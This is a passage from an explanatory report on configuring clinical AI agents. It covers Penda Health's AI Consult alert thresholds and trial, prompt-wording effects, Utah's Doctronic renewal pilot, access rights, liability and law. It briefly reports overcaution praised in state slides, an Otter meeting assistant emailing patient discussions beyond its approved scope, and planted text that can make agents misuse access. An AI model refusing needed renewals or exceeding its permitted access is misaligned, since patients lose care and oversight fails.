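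| Stage | Information added at this stage | An example that the prompt classes as red |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and main complaint | Age, sex, pregnancy, vital signs, complaint | All vital signs missing |
| Clinical notes | History and examination | A feverish child with a severe headache, and no check for a stiff neck |
| Investigations | Tests ordered and any results | A stool test for severe chest pain, and no heart tests |
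| Diagnosis | The clinician's diagnosis | Anemia in the blood count but not among the diagnoses |
| Treatment | Drugs and referrals | Antibiotics for a confirmed viral illness |

The model, OpenAI's now outdated GPT-4o, returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a check mark, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician does not have to change anything.

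Each run starts a new conversation containing only the prompt for that stage and the data from the current visit. The model therefore doesn't receive its own earlier advice, and it has information about previous visits only if the clinician types it in. One clinician complained that the tool kept changing its approach to treatment, which may be a result of this design.

Penda took several attempts to settle when the model should run. It first tried running the model when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to go back on it. Running the model when the clinician leaves a field solved that problem but created another. If a red alert about an earlier stage appeared while the clinician was writing notes, acknowledging it counted as leaving the notes field. The model then ran on the half-written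 notes and raised another red alert because they were incomplete. Engineers ended the loop by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered the model.

The green check mark was a late addition too. Without it, clinicians who saw no alert waited in case one was still coming. To keep waits short, Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models, even though those might have done better on hard cases. After the rollout slowed the system, engineers reworked the software to bring the average response time under three seconds.

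### Where red begins

An alert prevents an error only if the clinician acts on it, and clinicians stop acting on alerts that are usually wrong. A less sensitive setting can therefore prevent more errors. Suppose, for example, that 100 visits include 10 serious errors. A sensitive setting flags 9 of them, along with 41 visits where nothing is wrong. If the false alarms lead clinicians to act on only a fifth of the correct alerts, they fix about two errors. A stricter setting flags 6 of the errors and 6 visits where nothing is wrong. If clinicians act on 70% of those correct alerts, they fix about four errors.

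Penda had to set its alert thresholds by adjusting the wording of its prompts and the worked examples in them, whereas an engineer would adjust a number in a conventional alert system. Each example pairs a short case with the correct color. Penda added examples to make sure that missing vital signs produced a red alert, because a clinician needs vital signs to choose tests and reach a diagnosis safely. In one example, a four-year-old boy has a cough and difficulty breathing, but nobody has recorded his breathing rate, so the correct output is red.

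Penda moved the threshold the other way for the patient's history. In early tests, the model raised red alerts for missing details that a thorough doctor might well have asked about. Penda's clinicians would have had to drastically change how they wrote their notes to respond to all of them, so Penda reserved red for omissions that prevent proper diagnosis or treatment. The published prompt rules out red alerts for tangential gaps under the words "Dialed-up threshold", giving the example of a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat.

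Other lines correct assumptions that don't hold in Nairobi. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. The published prompt states that clinicians are not expected to measure blood pressure in children under 12. Another line explains that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, not a cephalosporin, an antibiotic class whose drugs often have similar-sounding names. A general model could easily confuse the two, and a developer outside Kenya might not notice.

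The published prompt for vital signs also contradicts itself. It lists breathing complaints with no recorded oxygen level or breathing rate as yellow, but a general principle further down and the example of the four-year-old boy both make the same omission red. The model may usually follow the example, but slightly different cases could get different colors for no medical reason. Contradictions like this are easy to introduce when several people revise a long prompt after each complaint.

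Korom and colleagues checked the colors against independent physicians' judgments of the same visits. The table gives the share of visits in which physicians found an error, according to the last color that AI Consult produced for that category:

| Category | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
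| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For diagnosis and treatment, the colors ranked visits in the right order, but physicians still found an error in a third of the treatment plans with a green check mark. For investigations, the color had almost no relation to whether the clinician had ordered the right tests. Few of these cases were red, but even yellow and green did not separate good choices from bad ones. A team with these results should rewrite the investigations prompt before adjusting anything else.

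### What changed in Penda's clinics

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, logging its alerts without showing them. The study's reported total is 39,849 visits, but the group sizes in the paper add up to 39,579. Two digits were probably swapped in the size of the AI group, which is 20,589 visits in the paper and 20,859 in OpenAI's announcement.

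A panel of 108 physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (roughly 29% of visits, compared with 35% without it) and 13% fewer treatment errors (roughly 49%, compared with 57%). They also made 10% fewer errors in choosing tests, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics.

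These gains required more than good thresholds. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues who never saw the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and began coaching clinicians. It also showed them their own rates of unresolved alerts and how they ranked among their peers. Their rate then fell to 20% of visits, while it stayed near 40% among clinicians who didn't see the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% in the main period.

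Clinicians also began to trigger fewer initial red alerts. The share of visits in which the first output for any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, and they found a similar fall when they looked only at treatment. Some of the fall may be due to learning, but clinicians whose rankings depend on red alerts also have a reason to find wording that doesn't trigger them.

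The same doubt applies to the error rates, because the physicians judged the visits only from documentation, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. A clinician who had always checked for neck stiffness but only now wrote it down would appear to have improved. The largest improvement, a 32% fall in history-taking errors, is the least convincing because the physicians were explicitly rating how thorough the documentation was.

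Fuller notes don't explain the changes in prescribing as easily. The physicians found inappropriate medication in 52.3% of visits with the tool and 59.4% without it. A fuller note can sometimes justify a drug, but it can't remove one from the list. In one case, an alert led a clinician to cancel an unnecessary antibiotic for a toddler with diarrhea.

When two of the physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair, with kappa values between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement of this kind would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it doesn't explain the improvement. But it does show that results can depend heavily on the choice of physician when there is only one, as in the ChatEHR test.

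Patients didn't report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to detect a difference that small, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. A randomized trial reported in 2026 has since examined patient outcomes. Visits with AI Consult also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and supplied the model, so independent replication matters more than usual.

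A well-chosen alert threshold can still fail. Early in the rollout, an infant in the AI group died after coming in with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. At that time, red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw these.

### How far wording controls a model

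Penda could tune its prompts because it watched thousands of outputs a day. Many developers rely instead on general advice, such as giving the model an expert role. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such roles in *The Persona Paradox* by changing one sentence in the system prompt. Five medical models had to decide whether patients should stay home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The researchers told each model that it was an emergency physician, an emergency nurse or a helpful assistant, or gave it no role.

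The emergency roles raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, but lowered it by about 10 points on 201 routine cases. These job titles made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points, in effect lowering the threshold for it without anyone intending to. That alone would improve accuracy where most patients need emergency care and reduce it where most don't, so the roles may have added no medical skill.

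Adding "cautious" or "bold" to the physician role had even less predictable effects. One model recommended emergency care for 72% of patients with "cautious" and 69% with "bold", while another recommended it for 85% with "cautious" and 87% with "bold". These differences are small, but a developer who adds "be cautious" expects a clear change in one direction. The models were fairly small, open and now dated, and current models may respond more consistently. A developer can check this by counting how often the agent recommends emergency care with and without the word.

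More elaborate instructions also have mixed effects. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025), two versions of a well-known prompting method improved three models' choice of diagnostic tests across 36 cases, but the method sometimes made results worse on other tasks. Worked examples can also mislead. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) notes that examples from one specialty may introduce ideas that are irrelevant in another. In an experiment described in Harvard Magazine, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School decided which patient in each of 200 simulated pairs should have priority, then compared his choices with those of three models. Giving the models samples of his decisions brought GPT-4's choices closer to his and moved Claude's further away.

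Even rewording that preserves a prompt's meaning can change a model's output. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) compared four equivalent versions of a prompt on models that process images and text. Decisions varied considerably with the wording, though some models varied much less than others. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), changing the words of a prompt caused a model to abandon the required output format, and changing the order led to a false diagnosis.

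AI Consult's software needs to find a color in a fixed place in the model's reply, and a broken format can prevent this. If the color is missing, the software should report that the check failed.

### Whose interests the instructions serve

Assigning the model a role can also change whose side it argues. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) discusses a short boy with low growth hormone levels and no clear cause. In Harvard Magazine's retelling of the example, GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when a researcher asked it to take the perspective of a pediatric endocrinologist. When the researcher asked for the perspective of a health insurer's representative on the same facts, it gave a scientific rationale for refusing to pay.

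Growth hormone is expensive, its benefit to a boy like this is uncertain, and human specialists and insurers also disagree about such cases, so it would be too simple to call one answer biased and the other neutral. The danger is that a family who doesn't know which role the model had could take a fluent, well-referenced refusal for a neutral medical opinion. Kohane, one of the authors, told an audience in 2025 that a 3% fall in insurers' approval rates across the system could redirect billions of dollars, so there is a strong motive to choose the wording of the instructions carefully.

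AI Consult's instructions also reflect values, though less visibly. Its treatment prompt sets a red alert for unnecessary antibiotics, which protects patients from side effects and the public from resistant bacteria. But Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving inappropriate medication (7.9%) than when all their medication was appropriate (12.3%). A clinic that cared mainly about keeping its customers would therefore have a reason to change the alert from red to yellow, a one-word edit that patients would never see.

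A drug company once paid for influence of this kind. Practice Fusion supplied free medical record software to doctors' offices and earned money from advertising and sponsorship. According to the US Department of Justice, it solicited nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer, later identified as Purdue Pharma, for an alert that prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and then offered treatment options that included opioids. The alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019, during an epidemic of opioid addiction.

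Practice Fusion let drug companies help choose the guidelines for sponsored alerts, set the criteria for when they appeared and, in some cases, draft the text. One of these, a pain alert, looked like ordinary clinical advice. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. Purdue pleaded guilty later that year to charges that covered its payments to Practice Fusion.

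Practice Fusion's alert displayed much the same content each time, so an investigator could collect copies. A language model instructed to "consider long-acting pain relief early" would phrase its advice differently for every patient, and each piece of advice might look defensible. An investigator could detect the bias only by reading the prompt or by comparing many outputs produced with and without that sentence.

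### From first draft to published prompt

A team should start with the decision the agent will affect and write down who will read the output, what that person may do next, and which mistake would be worse. It can then turn each aim into behavior that someone can test. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) reproduces a medical system prompt that shows why this can be difficult. The prompt tells the model to "prioritize truth and well being of the patient", an uncontroversial aim that doesn't specify what to do in a particular case. Another line, "Beware of not falling victim to the same blind spots" as the doctors, literally warns the model against avoiding those blind spots. A model will almost certainly interpret the line as intended, but a second reader should have caught the mistake.

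More specific instructions are easier to test:

| Vague instruction | Testable instruction | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful with missing data | If you find no mention of an allergy, write "no mention found" and list the dates and data types searched | A record with no allergy entry |
| Be cautious about breathing problems | Raise a red alert if a patient with a breathing complaint has no recorded breathing rate | Two identical cases, one with the rate and one without |
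| Use medical knowledge sensibly | Put anything that is not in the record under "General medical information" | A drug interaction that no note mentions |
| Avoid unnecessary alerts | Do not raise a red alert for a test that this clinic cannot perform | A child with no blood pressure reading at a clinic that has no child-sized cuff |

Clinic staff should supply the local facts, including which drugs the clinic stocks and which tests it can run. Someone who did not write the prompt should then check it for contradictions. Each threshold should appear in one place only, and the worked examples should agree with it.

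The team can now test the draft on cases that are not among those examples. These should include ordinary cases, cases just on either side of each threshold, and cases where necessary information is missing. The team should also reword the prompt slightly and run every case several times, since an instruction that works in only one phrasing is fragile. It needs about 149 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs in 2% of cases. At least two clinicians should score the results without knowing which draft produced them, and the team should look at the worst answers as well as the average.

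The next step is shadow mode, in which the agent runs on live visits without displaying anything, because invented cases can't show how often alerts will interrupt a real clinic. The team can count the red alerts and ask clinicians to judge a sample of them. It should also examine a sample of visits with no alert, to find problems the threshold misses. If red appears in nearly half of visits, as it did at Penda, either care has serious problems or the threshold is too low, and the clinicians' judgments should show which. Some faults will still appear only in use. Clinicians rejected about 13% of AI Consult's rated responses in the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the prompts, and 4% to 7% in later weeks.

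Every change to the prompt needs a version number, a date, an author and a reason. The log for each output should record the prompt version, the model, the data sources and the time range. Without this record, someone investigating a missed alert from March may read the prompt from June. The team should keep the old version ready to restore, and should repeat its tests after any change, including a change of model.

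Clinicians need a short description of the agent's configuration next to its output. For AI Consult, it might be "Checks this visit against Kenyan guidelines. Does not see earlier visits." Anyone who wants the full prompt and thresholds should be able to get them. They should come with the names of the people who wrote and approved them, and of any company that paid for or suggested part of the wording. If an agent works for an insurer, patients and their doctors should know that.

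Developers have some reasons to keep their prompts secret, whatever the law requires. A competitor could copy a prompt that took months to refine, and a doctor who knows an insurer's criteria could write notes to satisfy them. The second problem already exists with published insurance rules, and secrecy would also stop honest doctors from finding out what evidence a patient needs. A developer with a real security concern can remove the sensitive lines from the published version and let an outside reviewer read the whole prompt. Because Penda published its prompt, outsiders can see that a missing breathing rate is yellow in one paragraph and red in another.

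## Deciding what the agent may do without a clinician, and who answers for it

The clinician at Penda wrote the prescription, whatever color AI Consult gave the case. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing a chatbot that renews prescriptions itself. If the trial goes well, most renewals will eventually reach the pharmacy before any physician has looked at them. A mistake by this agent can leave a patient with the wrong tablets for three months, so the people who configure it have to decide what it may do as well as what it should write.

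### Five levels of permission

| Level | What the agent may do | Example | What stands between an error and the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Open parts of the record and answer questions | Finding an outside hospital's diagnosis | A clinician decides whether to use the answer |
| Draft | Write text that a person edits and signs | A discharge summary | A clinician signs it |
| Propose | Prepare an order that takes effect only on approval | A renewal that waits for a physician | A clinician approves it |
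| Act and report | Act, then tell a clinician who can reverse it | A renewal that a physician reviews the next day | Someone may reverse it in time |
| Act alone | Act, while people check only a sample | An appointment reminder | Usually nothing |

A hospital should set the agent's level of autonomy separately for each action. The same agent might send reminders on its own, propose blood tests, and only draft letters about a diagnosis.

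What an agent may do without a clinician depends on whether the data contain the facts needed for the decision, how easily someone can undo the action, and how bad an error would be. The data should be considered first. Suppose 1,000 people ask to renew lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Twenty of them feel well but have a potassium level at which a doctor would stop the drug. An agent without laboratory results will renew all 1,000 prescriptions. A physician who reviews the same information will probably approve them all too, so comparing their decisions would not reveal the 20 errors.

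Whether someone can undo a mistaken action depends partly on how soon anyone notices it. Prescriptions fall between appointments, which a clerk can move, and injections, which nobody can take back. A pharmacist can cancel a prescription before the patient collects it, and a 30-day supply limits the damage better than a 90-day supply. When judging severity, the team should consider the worst plausible result as well as the usual one.

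Refusing to act can also cause harm. A patient who runs out of clopidogrel soon after receiving a heart stent may develop a clot in the stent. If the agent lacks the facts to renew such a drug, it should pass the request to a person quickly, since a refusal alone could leave the patient with no tablets.

The levels below are reasonable starting points:

| Action | Deciding facts in the data? | Can someone undo it? | Worst plausible error | Highest level |
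|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding a patient of an appointment | Yes | Yes | A missed visit | Act alone |
| Renewing a hay fever tablet for 30 days | Mostly, if the patient answers well | Yes, by stopping it | Usually minor | Act and report |
| Renewing lisinopril with no recent blood test | No | Only if someone tests the blood | Dangerous heart rhythm | Propose, once the physician has the result |
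| Giving potassium into a vein | Yes, if the result is recent | No | Death | Propose |
| Telling a caller that abdominal pain can wait | Often not, since nobody has examined the caller | Only if the caller rings back | Death | Draft for a nurse |

### What Doctronic's chatbot can check

Utah officials can temporarily suspend certain rules so that a company can test an AI product, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how Doctronic's service works. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

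A patient proves their identity through an outside verification company, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. It also queries Surescripts, a national network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

The chatbot then asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had the usual monitoring tests. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent illness. If the answers satisfy its clinical rules, the system sends the patient's pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

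The agent may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It must escalate cases that are complex, fall outside the guidelines, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can tell that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a physician.

These checks are sensible, but they rely almost entirely on the patient's answers and the pharmacy data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a clinic's record might add recent blood results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, reactions to drugs, and notes from other doctors. A drug can still look active in pharmacy data after a specialist has told the patient to stop taking it. Drug Topics (2026) adds that the system, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure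 of someone who wants more lisinopril.

Asking the patient fills only some of these gaps. A patient may truthfully say that she had her blood test last month but not know the result. A critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which Nonalgorithmic summarizes, points out that Doctronic's public materials do not show that the system receives laboratory results or physicians' notes. If it doesn't receive laboratory results, a high potassium level cannot trigger any of its escalation rules.

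### Which drugs it may renew

The original list had 192 entries, from vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner. According to the memorandum, the list excluded injections, short courses of antibiotics and "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". But it included levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests, and spironolactone, which can raise potassium much as lisinopril does.

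A contradiction in the state's memorandum weakens its main argument. The office considered three options: require access to the patient's record or a free telehealth appointment, encourage one of these but let patients decline both, or change nothing. It recommended the second, partly because the list of eligible drugs supposedly already excluded those for which a full record matters most. Yet the same memorandum proposed that Doctronic have current laboratory values on file before releasing apixaban and two other drugs that prevent clots. It also proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

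The office also had better arguments. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the service might help most. Doctors often review ordinary renewals less carefully than patients imagine, since a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed.

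The memorandum acknowledges that these comparisons are limited, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. Changes over time matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for. The office therefore proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. For the three anti-clotting drugs, it proposed a physician visit at about 90 days and questions about bleeding before every refill, with any "yes" going to a physician.

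Slides from the State of Utah list the removal of one drug, a clearer process for certain others, and "improved" requirements for records and continuity of care. Setting conditions for each drug is better than applying a single rule to the whole list, because omeprazole for heartburn and apixaban to prevent a stroke do not need the same safeguards.

### How the state phased in autonomy

The agreement's three phases correspond to the top three levels of permission. In Phase One a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so the agent only proposes. In Phase Two the agent acts and a physician reviews each case afterwards. In Phase Three physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, along with the escalated cases.

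The agreement sets the first phase at 250 patients and the second at 1,000, while Nonalgorithmic describes the limits as applying to each group of medicines. Counting each group separately is safer, because 250 correct renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence that the agent will renew blood thinners correctly.

Phase Three would catch few rare errors. If the agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and two are dangerous, a random 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 19% chance. Physicians could review many more of the dangerous renewals for the same effort by sampling riskier drugs more heavily.

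About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. When the system and a physician disagreed, Doctronic's analysis rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

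Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months of data, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the judgments. The State of Utah slides add that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and describe the system as overcautious, "which is good". Overcaution is only partly good, because a patient whom the system wrongly turns away may go without a drug.

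The latest figures, which KUER published in October and Nonalgorithmic relays, cover January to September 2026. Of 2,317 refill requests, the AI completed just under 600, or about a quarter. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. But in 13 of the reviewed renewals, reviewers raised a safety concern and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. That is just over 2% if physicians reviewed every completed renewal, and more if they reviewed fewer.

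The 97% figure measures how well the agent interprets the information it receives. If the reviewing physicians had only the same information, as in the lisinopril example, the figure cannot show how often a missing blood result would have changed the decision. To find out, the state could obtain full clinic records for a sample of patients and ask physicians to decide again using those records.

The absence of adverse events is also weak evidence of safety. With 600 renewals and no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 in 200. The agreement requires Doctronic to report only harm it becomes aware of, and a hospital that treats someone for high potassium may not know where the last prescription came from.

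In July every renewal still went to a physician first, and the company expected to fully automate refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). If the limit of 250 applies to each group of medicines and only completed renewals count, at most two groups could have reached it by the end of September. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state. This improves on the original plan, which the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* criticized for lacking independent evaluation after launch.

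### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on April 20, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called on the state to suspend the program immediately. They were concerned that the system would authorize refills without the necessary clinical oversight.

The American College of Physicians also objected that renewals are often more complex than they look. When a patient requests more tablets, the doctor may discover that a disease has got worse or that a drug is causing harm. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, told the Associated Press that after six months he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed.

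The state replied a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was reviewing every renewal, which in their view already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that Doctronic reports every month, and that the state can cancel the agreement. They also invited the board to review the data.

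This reply answers the objection only for Phase One, and the board's main worry was about what would come after it. Review by a licensed physician makes Phase One much safer than an autonomous system. But physicians can review every case and still lack the fact that matters, so the state also needs to show that the data are sufficient before it ends physician review.

Doctronic's founders argued that leaving things as they are is the greater danger. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* quotes them on the 125,000 Americans who, by one estimate, die each year because they do not take their medication as prescribed. The founders are right to compare the pilot with current care, but this figure is little evidence of what the pilot can achieve, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, which a quick renewal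 does not solve. Their argument needs evidence that Doctronic's patients miss fewer doses than similar patients who renew in the usual way.

KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes an earlier statement in which the company promised "continued physician involvement throughout". In Phase Three, most renewals would involve a physician only if one picked the case for review.

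### How much autonomy agents have elsewhere

Utah's experiment is unusual. In a Stanford-led study from February, *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build, install or use healthcare AI in the United States. Nearly all said current systems needed constant human oversight, and one called them "0% autonomous". An assistant for programming brain stimulators had cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five, but a clinician still reviewed every setting.

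The participants gave reasons beyond the quality of the models. Surgeons remain legally responsible for what happens to their patients, so they hesitate to trust a tool that is sometimes wrong. Companies start with billing and insurance approvals because errors there rarely injure anyone. One participant distinguished primary care, where a later visit can correct a mistake, from the emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. Another, who runs a startup, warned that even paperwork can become dangerous, because a small error rate would eventually harm someone if software wrote patients' histories straight into permanent records.

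The sample was small, mostly researchers and developers, and partly recruited through participants' own contacts. The interviews also ended in December 2025, a month before Doctronic launched. One participant doubted that anyone would ever want an agent to go from diagnosing to prescribing. By October 2026, Utah had authorized an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, though doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

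Utah has approved other pilots. Legion Health can renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, mentions physical therapy after childbirth. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

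The interviewees' account therefore still fits most clinical decisions, including the acne prescriptions, where the agent only proposes. It fits office work less well, since MUSC Health's agents already complete many insurance requests without a person. Michelle Mello of Stanford Law School considers most drugs in the Doctronic pilot low risk, but warns that approving one use can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone intended. A written rule for each action makes such an expansion visible, because someone has to change the rule.

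### Access rights and agents that nobody approved

A limit on what an agent may do works only if the hospital's computers enforce it. An agent that should only read laboratory results, but runs under a doctor's login, may also be able to order drugs. It is safer to give each agent its own account, with access only to the patients, data types and actions its task requires. Stanford's hospice screening, for example, has to read 600 charts but does not need to change any of them.

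Some agents never go through this process. In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department (Bettelheim, 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*). The 72% is a share of officials, not of agents, and Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, sells digital security. In the same survey, 28% of organizations had agents in regular use and another 44% were testing new uses.

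In 2024, a meeting assistant from the company Otter joined a physicians' meeting at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The software needed no access to medical records because the doctors were discussing the patients aloud. An email to 65 people is very hard to undo, although many users would think of a meeting summary as a harmless draft.

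Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, recommends credentials that let an agent perform one task for a limited time. The hospital can also keep a register of approved agents, block unknown ones from meetings and clinical systems, and make approval quick enough that staff do not bypass it. Another reason to keep an agent's access narrow is that text planted in a note, message or uploaded file can make the agent misuse it.

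### Who answers for an error

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, it is clear whom the patient can sue or report to a licensing board. When an agent does so, the cause may be the company that trained the model, the developer who wrote the system prompt, the hospital that chose the data or the clinician who clicked "approve".

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe how developers, hospitals and clinicians can each shift responsibility to another. Developers call the system just a tool, hospitals cite the supplier's promises, and clinicians remain liable under US malpractice law whether they follow bad advice or ignore good advice. Mello adds that courts have not settled liability for this kind of AI, mostly because few such cases have reached them.

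Utah's agreement changes some of these responsibilities. The state will not discipline a clinician solely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, if the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. It also exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it. Patients still have the right to sue, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its AI.

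Suing could still be difficult. When the state reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May, it found a clause saying that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, which at $4 a renewal usually means $200. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and the state's slides list changes to the terms. But the critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, published at the end of August, still described a cap, a denial of the relationship and compulsory individual arbitration, though it may describe an older version of the terms.

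A harmed patient also needs evidence. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point. If the agent renewed lisinopril without a blood result, the logs should show which data it received, which rules it applied and whether a physician approved the renewal. Without a right to see those logs, a patient may be unable to show whether the fault lay in the model, the rules or the missing data.

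### What the law covers

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless an exemption applies. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision support for health professionals. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software. Software that analyzes medical images or signals does not qualify. In its guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, the FDA asks developers to describe the inputs and logic in plain language and to point out missing or unexpected data.

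Citations like Scout's help a doctor check the facts behind a recommendation, but they do not fully explain how the model got from those facts to the advice. A tool that only retrieves information is therefore easier to justify than one that recommends a treatment.

The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly, and a renewal that no clinician reviews beforehand is unlikely to qualify. Doctronic's executives say instead that their AI is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

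Since January 2025, a separate federal rule, HTI-1, has required suppliers of certified record systems to give users 31 pieces of information about the predictive tools they supply, including the intended use, the training data, test results and who funded the development. Disclosing the funder might have exposed an arrangement like Practice Fusion's. But the rule largely does not cover tools that a hospital builds for itself, and in December 2025 the government proposed removing these disclosures. A hospital should check whether that proposal has taken effect before relying on them.

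The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include emergency triage and most AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. Article 13 requires instructions for use that explain the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and, where appropriate, the input data it needs. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and keeps them aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Under Article 26, a hospital must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant.

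The Act originally applied these duties to emergency triage from August 2, 2026, and to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, so a supplier should take its deadline from the current amended text.

Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association has issued a brief assigning distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organizations. The association argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. The association represents physicians, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound where a hospital has hidden the prompt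 or limited the data without telling anyone.

These rules differ in how far they reach beyond the model:

| Rule | Whom it addresses | System prompt | Data sources |
|---|---|---|---|
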